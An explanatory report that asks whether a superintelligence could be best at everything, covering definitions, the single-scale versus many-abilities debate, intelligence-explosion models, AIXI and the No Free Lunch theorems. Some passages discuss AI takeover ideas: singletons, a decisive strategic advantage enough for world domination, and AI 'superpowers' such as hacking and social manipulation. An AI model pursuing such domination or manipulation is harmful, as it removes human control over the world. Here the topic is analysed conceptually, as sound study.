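# Could a superintelligence be unrivalled in general? Quantity and quality in intelligence

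## What do superintelligence, unrivalled and singleton mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually an artificial one, that thinks far better than humans in almost every field. Nobody has built one, but people have argued about the idea since the 1960s. One question is whether a single artificial mind could be better than every rival across the whole range of mental work. A related question is whether a mind that becomes more intelligent only gets more of what it already had, or can gain something of a different kind.

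Much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. "Superintelligence", "unrivalled" and "singleton" (a world order with a single decision-maker at the top) are separate ideas, and a system could fit any one of them without fitting the other two, although they can all sound like names for the same all-powerful machine.

### From Good's machine to ASI

The modern discussion starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He inferred that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The definition covers all intellectual activities, so a single exception would disqualify a machine. But it compares the machine with one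 person at a time, so a machine could meet the definition even if a large team could still outperform it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) gave a less strict definition, under which a superintelligence far outthinks even the most gifted people "in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill with other people among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that only proved theorems would not qualify, however good it was at proving them. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would run on one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) credits that wording with making the term formal, and this report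 uses "superintelligence" in that sense from here on.

The book also distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as the typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*.

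That last definition uses the very word that needs explaining. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives a more helpful one, in which a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice", and need not be better or faster at the things humans can already do. The usual comparison is with other animals, on the thought that speeding up a dog's brain would not turn it into a human one.

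The forms suit different work. Many minds help when a task can be split into parts that are done in parallel, though they have to spend effort communicating. *Are corporations superintelligent*, a piece on the EA Forum, says that large companies can do things far beyond any individual, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. The same piece uses the example of ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time to show that adding people does not always add quality.

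According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it is. He thinks they have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. If that is right, the form a superintelligence takes matters most at the beginning.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set a more demanding and more concrete bar. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and reserve ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is not an ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain. They think it matters little whether an ASI is one mind or millions of copies working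 together, and they set the bar high partly to avoid arguing about it.

They also give rough numbers for what an ASI can do. It reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it does the job perhaps ten times faster. Even ten thousand people working for ten years comes to 100,000 years of expert work. Nobody could run this as a test, and the numbers are meant to make the idea concrete.

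The definition fixes people's tools at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, humans could in the extreme case match an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. But with the date fixed, a system could meet the definition and still have a close rival in a present-day company whose staff work with present-day AI. Genewein and colleagues consider a "human obsolescence" definition that would avoid this problem, under which a system is an ASI once it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They don't adopt it because it could be considerably harder to meet, and because they think it tempts readers to conclude that people would have no part left to play.

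### Better than whom, and at what?

The definitions differ in whom a superintelligence must surpass. For Good it is one clever person, and for Bostrom in 1997 it is the best human brains. The 2014 book adds "strong superintelligence", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote as a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Humanity with its tools is much harder to surpass than any one human, especially when those tools include AI.

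None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to surpass other advanced AIs of its time. Two superintelligences could therefore coexist, each far more intelligent than any human, and neither would be unrivalled. The definitions leave open whether one system could be unrivalled among *all* minds, including artificial ones.

Suppose the rivals are fixed. "Unrivalled in general" still has at least four readings.

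In what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model, all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Being unrivalled then means being at the top of that line, like the tallest person in a room. This reading requires intelligence to be something like height, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny.

System X **dominates** system Y if X is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. If *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are their scores on task *i*, this means that *xᵢ ≥ yᵢ* for every task and *xᵢ > yᵢ* for at least one. This definition doesn't require anyone to decide which tasks matter most, but X doesn't dominate Y if Y is better at even one task.

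A system could be unrivalled in the sense of having the **best weighted average** score across all tasks, with more important tasks given more weight. The best-known formal measure of machine intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. By construction, the agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not earn the highest reward on every individual task, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under that weighting.

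**Unbeatable in a contest.** Here the systems meet as opponents, in a game, a market or a war, and the question is who wins.

A small example shows how far these come apart. Take two systems and three abilities, each with a score out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 90 | 50 | 78.3 | 58.5 |
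| Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

X leads comfortably when the three skills have equal weights. When negotiation gets most of the weight, Y leads by more than X did. If mathematics and programming share the remaining weight equally, Y overtakes X when negotiation gets about 53% of the total. X's and Y's abilities are the same throughout. Neither dominates the other, since X is better at mathematics and programming and Y is better at negotiation.

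In general, a system that dominates its rival scores higher overall under any set of positive weights. If neither dominates, there are always weights that put either one ahead, so a claim to be "best overall" depends on a choice of weights that needs its own defence. Averages also depend on how the tests are scored. If the examiners stretched the negotiation scale so that 50 became 20 and 70 became 90, Y would win even with equal weights (76.7 against 68.3). Such stretching never changes dominance, which depends only on which system is ahead on each test.

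The outcome of a contest depends on the abilities it tests. If X and Y have to bargain over a scarce supply of chips, negotiating skill matters, and X's mathematical ability may not. An opponent who can choose the type of contest will choose one where X is weak. "Unbeatable" also differs slightly from "unrivalled". Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game, so both are unbeatable, but neither is unrivalled because each has an equal.

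### Singletons and decisive advantages

Intelligence gives an agent power by helping it win contests, and a singleton is defined by its power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

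A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship as well as an AI. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and can enforce it, provided that it coordinates behaviour worldwide. A singleton may contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does, but there cannot be an independent power within its reach. For example, a government of all the Earth would not count if self-governing space colonies could challenge it.

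A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book, is a lead in technology or other assets large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. How large a lead is enough depends on the surroundings. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might be insufficient today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

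The advantage is a position and a singleton is an outcome, and either can occur without the other. Whoever holds the advantage might decline to use it, and states of roughly equal strength might form a world government by treaty, without a superior intelligence leading it. How a lead in intelligence would produce either one is a separate question, and the answer depends on much besides intelligence.

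### More of the same, or a change of kind

A gain in intelligence is quantitative if the old system could match it with more time, more memory or more copies of itself. It is qualitative in the strict sense if no amount of these resources would be enough, and in the practical sense if the old system would need more of them than is feasible.

Cameras give a clear example of the strict sense. A single colour camera can tell a red light from a green one of the same brightness, but a thousand black-and-white cameras with unlimited storage cannot. This is a gap in perception, and strict gaps in thinking are harder to find, because a patient person with enough paper can work through any computation a machine can perform, step by step.

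In the practical sense, a gain can be qualitative even if it is strictly quantitative, meaning that the old system would eventually get the same result. Suppose a problem has 2¹⁰⁰ possible solutions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the old system can only try them one by one, at a billion a second. A full search would take it about 40 trillion years, and a million copies sharing the work would still need 40 million years. A new system that finds a shortcut solves the problem in a few hours.

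Real problems are often somewhat like this. Genewein and colleagues observe that just adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. The phrase "just can't in practice" suggests that Bostrom's quality superintelligence also belongs to the practical sense. The limits of what is practical vary, because something nobody can afford this year may be cheap in ten years, and a government can pay for things that a small company cannot.

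Whether a superintelligence could be unrivalled depends partly on whether its lead over other AIs is quantitative or qualitative. If the lead is quantitative, a rival's owners can catch up by buying more hardware and running more copies. If it is qualitative, that plan fails, and the leader could stay ahead of a competitor with many times its hardware. The lead only needs to be qualitative in the practical sense, as long as "affordable" refers to the rival's budget.

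A qualitative lead need not last longer than a quantitative one. A quantitative lead can last if the leader also controls the supply of chips. It can also be decisive in a race, where a rival cannot get more time. A slower mind of equal quality might eventually find every one of the leader's moves and still lose, because the contest would already be over. A qualitative lead lasts only until a rival discovers the same improvement or steals it.

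## Is intelligence one quantity or many?

Under the linear model, some system must be the most intelligent, unless two tie for first place. But if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, there may be no most intelligent system. Critics of superintelligence have made this point for more than a decade. Several of the people they criticise agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but the two sides disagree about how much follows from that.

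### The case against a single scale

In his blog essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) compares the usual picture of intelligence to a decibel scale, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses at the loud end and a superintelligence louder still. Kelly asks how anyone would rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, which no existing measurement can do. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but thinks that "no one entity will do all we do better".

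His argument from evolution is weaker than his argument from engineering. He infers that there is no ladder with humans at the top because every living species has the same three billion years of evolution behind it. But species with equally long ancestries can still differ in ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed. The engineering argument is that improving a design in one respect usually makes it worse in another, which is why a Swiss Army knife does many jobs but none of them as well as a dedicated tool. If minds work like that, a gain in one ability tends to come at the expense of others, and a mind that is best at everything would be very hard to build.

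Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no neutral way to list and weight all the possible goals and environments. Someone could try to build a single scale by listing the types of task, weighting them, testing a system on all of them and combining the results into one number. The formula could even penalise a system heavily for failing at something important. But if Model X gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there would always be an about equally plausible Model Y that gave a very different number. People tend to pick goals and environments that suit people, but a scale that suited dolphins could just as fairly mark humans down for being unable to echolocate.

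They also doubt that a single capacity underlies the various skills. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, but it isn't obvious that this draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't establish that they match human intelligence in general.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant systems" to mean AIs far above human level in some areas and well below it in others. Schneider includes present-day chatbots in this group. She warns that anyone who expects AI to behave just like a person before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will keep this uneven profile, which they call "strange intelligence", because its architecture is so different from ours.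 They consider this much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything.

The argument about weights counts against the claim that a system has the best average, but it doesn't affect dominance, which doesn't depend on the weights. The prediction about uneven profiles does count against dominance, though it could turn out to be wrong. It also concerns the differences between AIs and humans. Two AIs with the same architecture might share most of their blind spots, and then the larger one could easily be better than the smaller one at everything.

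### Are humans general?

Kelly also denies that humans have general-purpose minds. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make this their main claim in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, is a co-author. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. They say he is good by human standards but not objectively, because humans are bad at chess and programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write. They think evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, which would explain why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers.

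LeCun had already taken this position in public. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues understand Hassabis to mean that general intelligence is the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On this view the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

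Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and, even if true, misses the point. Real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that turns 300 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer has a full table of 2³⁰⁰ rows, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most such rules have no description much shorter than the table, so no machine could follow most of them either. Hassabis is talking about unlimited resources and LeCun about limited ones, so they could both be right. Neither position settles whether one AI could surpass all the others on the problems that anyone cares about.

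The claim about specialisation is more relevant. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either, because it must divide its capacity between them. Kelly's Swiss Army knife makes the same point, which holds most clearly when the generalist and the specialists have equal budgets. A generalist with more resources can still do better, as when a large hospital has a better heart unit than a small clinic that treats only hearts. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each question to a part of the network that suits it. Their argument is therefore more relevant to how to build a system that leads everywhere than to whether anyone can build one.

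They propose that AI research aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This goal is quite close to superintelligence, though the system doesn't need to have mastered all the human tasks at once. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, but a system might learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, so someone would still have to decide how much each skill counts towards an overall score.

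### What grows in an intelligence explosion?

Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale matters most in arguments about an intelligence explosion, in which machines that are good at designing machines set off runaway growth. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional, potentially infinite quantity and even writes differential equations for it. Davis expected Bostrom to answer that this was only a simplification, but he complains that the argument depends on it "rather strongly". Without a single number, he thinks, there is much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

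Processing speed and memory are real quantities, but Davis says nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, across animals or between people. He accepts Bostrom's observation that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. But he doesn't think it follows that AI will cross the smaller gap faster, partly because we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

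Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, makes a similar objection in more detail. He finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a measurable quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He accuses Bostrom of switching between them. A machine with all human abilities would be good at designing AIs, since that is a human ability, but a set of separate abilities isn't a single variable that Bostrom can put into a growth equation. A one-dimensional quantity would fit the equation, but a machine with a lot of it, such as one that passes IQ tests, might not be good at designing AIs. Fodor therefore rates a quick takeoff (a rapid rise to superintelligence) as likely if intelligence is the one-dimensional quantity and highly unlikely if it is the full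 set of human abilities. He reverses these ratings for the chance that a machine would acquire all of Bostrom's "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation.

Rob Bensinger replied to Davis in 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He says that Bostrom uses one dimension only as a toy model. Bostrom describes the equations as "intended for illustration only", and writes that one could instead represent a system's abilities as "a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". Bostrom also says that knowing an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would tell us almost nothing, since it might just be very good at IQ tests.

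Bensinger prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which doesn't use the word "intelligence". In it, people create a system that programs better than they do, which creates one that programs better still, and so on. Programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, so those explode too.

A commenter on Fodor's post makes the mathematical point briefly: an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. This is easy to check. Let *x* be a system's skill at programming and *y* its skill at designing experiments, and suppose that each helps the system to improve the other:

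d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *y*  and  d*y*/d*t* = *b* · *x*

If *a* and *b* are both positive, the two skills soon grow exponentially at the rate √(*ab*), and showing this doesn't require combining them into one score. But if *b* is zero, so that better programming doesn't improve experiments, *y* stays constant and *x* grows only linearly.

Bensinger is right, then, that explosive growth doesn't require intelligence to be a single dimension. But Davis was also right that the argument partly relied on that assumption, because something has to replace it. Chalmers's version replaces it with a correlation between programming ability and other abilities. Bensinger more or less accepts that this is needed, since one of his five core questions is whether a burst of self-improvement would spread to the other abilities people care about or leave them far behind.

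He also defends using rough quantities with a story about a Sumerian merchant. The merchant notices that writing lets people collect good ideas, and concludes that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. The merchant has no unit for knowledge, and in hindsight there were several knowledge explosions of different kinds, but his prediction is better than expecting nothing to change.

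That defence works for vague predictions, but some predictions are precise. In Bostrom's illustrative model, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, but by 17.9 months it is a thousand times its starting level, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea that applies to machines, but he thinks that people who make such large claims must say what the quantity is. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Anyone who believes that has to explain in what sense, and why more of this quantity would bring a matching increase in the ability to design AIs.

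Thorstad thinks that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This evidence also depends on the choice of units. On the Elo scale used for chess, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. It is therefore reasonable for Thorstad to demand that claims about growth name the quantity that is growing, and this applies to sceptics who say that growth is slow as much as to people who expect an explosion.

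### Better in every dimension

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He leaves open whether machine intelligence has one dimension or many, but says that "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning in either case. He gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes many skills, such as running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they are all far better than him at every one of those skills. In the same way, a machine could be more intelligent than a person by surpassing them in every dimension of intelligence. Felten expects this to happen gradually, with machines passing us in one dimension after another.

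This refutes Kelly's claim that the concept is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anything will ever satisfy the concept. A reader's comment below the post points out that we know the component skills of a centre fielder fairly well, while it's not clear that we know those of intelligence. Felten's comparison is also between professionals and an amateur. Among the professionals, one may throw harder and another may hit better, so there may well be no player who is best at everything. To be unrivalled, an AI would have to beat its strongest rivals.

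*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is a parody that offers seven "proofs" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of them is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless. It could refer to height, volume, weight or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some metrics and smaller on others. This reasoning must be wrong, because cargo ships are larger than humans, and the parody suggests that Kelly's reasoning is wrong in the same way.

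In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, Togelius (2023) finds the jokes clever but says they rely on intelligence being the same sort of thing as mass. Unlike intelligence, mass has a simple definition that doesn't depend on any particular organism. He suggests that intelligence might instead be like colour, where red, green and blue vary independently and each has a maximum, or like travel, where going north rules out going south. It might also be like funniness. Most people agree that some jokes are funnier than others, but it is hard to imagine one ten times as funny as the best they have heard.

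Garfinkel and colleagues' parody shows that having many metrics is not enough to make "larger" meaningless. But the parody works because the metrics of size tend to move together. Doubling an object's length in every direction gives it four times the surface area and eight times the volume. Lamp posts, which the parody mentions in a footnote as machines that exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", are an exception because they are tall without being wide. We need to know whether advanced AIs will exceed humans on most metrics of intelligence together, as cargo ships do on metrics of size, or only on a few, as lamp posts do.

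Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, deny that intelligence is a single scale in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a piece in the newsletter AGI Friday, concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in some specific ways. Any such advantage stopped mattering at some point, since chimpanzees now survive because humans let them.

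So this reply depends on who would win a contest rather than on dominance. It shows that a gap can be so wide that the loser's remaining strengths don't help, but it is only one example of such a gap and doesn't show how wide the gap between a leading AI and the runner-up would be. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the newsletter piece, also expects very capable AIs to keep doing some things incredibly badly. They will learn to avoid their weak areas, as people turn on the lights before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will run into some of them anyway.

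### Two readings of the same data

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) tries to explain why AI researchers disagree so much about the same results. In the paper's terms, realists believe that intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common measure. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which is excellent in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest. A realist would say that ants and humans solve the same path-planning problem in different ways, while a pluralist would say that they are solving different problems.

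Language models improve in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Realists see models getting better at many different tasks together and infer that they are approaching general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at optimising for the tests they chose. When GPT-4 failed at long-term planning, realists said it lacked a component that more engineering could add, and pluralists took such failures as signs of a basic mismatch with human thought. Realists worry most about a single superintelligent agent, and pluralists about many separate harms, such as biased court decisions.

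Oldenburg and colleagues base this on an analysis of selected papers, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many researchers hold each view. They also describe the two views as ends of a spectrum. They acknowledge that thorough pluralism has an awkward problem. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. But part of the dispute is empirical. People can measure whether a system that improves at one task also tends to improve at others, and the answer matters a great deal for dominance.

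### Fifty abilities

Suppose intelligence consists of 50 abilities, and a new system has a 95% chance of being ahead of its closest rival on each. How likely is it to be ahead on all of them?

If the abilities are independent, the chance of being ahead on all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a system that is the clear favourite on each ability is very likely to be behind on at least one. If the abilities are perfectly correlated, a system that is ahead on one is ahead on all of them, and the chance is 95%. The table adds two cases in between and repeats the calculation for 500 abilities. The second row assumes that the leads follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two.

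| How the leads are related | Ahead on all 50 | Ahead on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two | about 53% | about 25% |
| Five clusters, each moving as one | 77% | 77% |
| Moving together perfectly | 95% | 95% |

Kelly and Felten are each right about some of these rows. Kelly's prediction that no entity will be better at everything is almost certainly correct if abilities are independent, while Felten's centre fielder is a realistic model if they are strongly correlated, however many skills the game involves. Having ten times as many abilities makes dominance practically impossible in the first row but changes nothing in the last two, so the number of abilities matters less than how strongly they are correlated.

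The number of skills on a list of intellectual abilities depends partly on how finely someone divides them. Someone could split mathematics into algebra, geometry and forty other skills, which would make the list much longer. But a system that is ahead in algebra is probably ahead in geometry too, so its chance of leading on every skill would fall much less than the longer list suggests.

In every row, the system is ahead on an average of 47.5 of the 50 abilities, whatever the correlation. A higher correlation makes its weaknesses more likely to occur together, and with perfect correlation there is a 5% chance that it is behind on everything. Trade-offs have the opposite effect. If a limited budget forces the designers to neglect two or three abilities every time, and the rival is ahead on those, the chance of leading on all 50 is zero, even though the chance of leading on each one is still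 about 95%.

The size of the lead also matters. A system with a 99.9% chance of leading on each of 50 abilities would have a 95% chance of leading on all of them, even if the abilities were independent. The gap between a professional and an amateur may be that large. Two equally good systems would each have a 50% chance of leading on any given ability. If the abilities were independent, either system leading on all 50 would be about as likely as 50 coin tosses all landing the same way. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, one system would lead on all 50, but a tiny improvement might be enough for the other to overtake it on all of them.

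## Can any agent be best at every task?

Anyone who claims that one agent is best at *every* task has to say what counts as a task. The broadest workable definition is anything that a computer could set, which covers far more than fifty abilities. Two mathematical results about sets of tasks this broad seem to conflict, but both are correct because they weight the tasks differently. One identifies an agent with the highest possible average score, and the other shows that all methods are equally good on average.

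### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar if it is right. Nobody explains the game to the agent, so it has to learn from the rewards. With fair coins, the best policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) is always to guess one, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a good agent will notice the bias after a while and change its guess.

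Legg and Hutter then consider the agent's expected total reward, *V*, in every environment that a computer could simulate. They only allow environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so *V* always lies between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

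They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high complexity, because no short program would print them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The score of an agent *π* is then the sum, over all the environments *μ*, of weight times expected reward:

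Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with 30 bits about one billionth, so success in the first counts as much as success in a million environments like the second. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is complex enough to have little weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude program that only remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher.

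### The best average

AIXI, the agent with the highest score, considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute *K* in general, and even if one could, the planning would take far too long.

AIXI has the best average, but it isn't the best in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the 13th note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

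An agent can also beat AIXI by starting with the right knowledge. For example, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although self-driving software would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues think a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as its rival, but they accept that even then a more specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is only guaranteed to overtake it eventually, as the set of tasks grows broader.

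### Left and right

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets full reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. In one version, going left leads to heaven and going right leads to hell. In another, the directions are swapped. An agent can't tell the two apart before it chooses, so no agent can do best in both, and therefore none can be best at every task.

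If an agent goes left with probability *p*, its expected score is *p* in the first environment and 1 − *p* in the mirrored one. The two expected scores add up to 1 however intelligent the agent is.

Intelligence doesn't help here because the agent only finds out where it is when it's too late. Suppose instead that it chooses 100 times and gets a point whenever it picks the correct side. A learner can start with left and switch to right if left gives no point.

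| Agent | One choice: left pays | One choice: right pays | 100 choices: left pays | 100 choices: right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Coin toss each time (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 100 | 99 |

With 100 choices, the learner dominates "always left", because it scores the same when left is rewarded and much higher when right is rewarded. It still isn't best at every task, since "always right" beats it by one point when right is rewarded. So even where no agent can be best at everything, the best all-rounder may do almost as well as each specialist does at its own task.

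Once the list includes all computable environments, no agent dominates another. An agent is **Pareto optimal** if no other agent dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, including doing nothing.

The proof starts with any policy and a challenger that supposedly dominates it. The two must act differently in some situation. We can construct an environment that leads both of them into that situation, then gives full reward for ever to the original policy's action and nothing to any other. The challenger does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the original policy. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". For example, "always left" has a buddy that gives no reward for the first choice and then rewards an agent for ever if it goes left again. The learner would switch to right and get nothing.

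### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A search algorithm looks for a good option among a finite number and can only find out how good an option is by checking it. Wolpert and Macready counted how many different options an algorithm checked and ignored how long it took. Someone looking for the highest point does no better on average by climbing hills than by descending them or checking places at random.

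For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a player is looking for a 1. If all eight ways of filling the boxes are equally likely, then whatever the player finds in the first box, each of the others contains a 1 in half of the remaining cases, so no rule for choosing the next box can help. But if the numbers never decrease from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. A player who opens the right-hand box first then finds a 1 in three of the four cases, compared with one case for a player who opens the left-hand box first.

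Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie on a finite set of problems. All the problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the options in any of them must produce a problem in the set. The ordered boxes don't meet this condition, because shuffling 001 can produce 100, which is not in the set. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it.

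The learner in the table also relies on some regularity in the world. If the side that scores could change from round to round, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If all of them were weighted equally, past rounds would give no information about the next one, and every agent would average 50 points.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that the theorems matter even though the real world doesn't weight all problems equally. He treats the equal weights as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world, and says that unequal weights justify a particular algorithm only if they favour the problems it is good at. In a second theorem, he proves that the algorithms also tie when their performance is averaged over all the ways of assigning probabilities to problems.

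One of Wolpert's examples is about scientific method. A scientist tests several methods on held-back data and picks the one that did best, while a colleague picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well. Hardly anyone would choose as the colleague does, and Wolpert thinks this reveals an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down mathematically.

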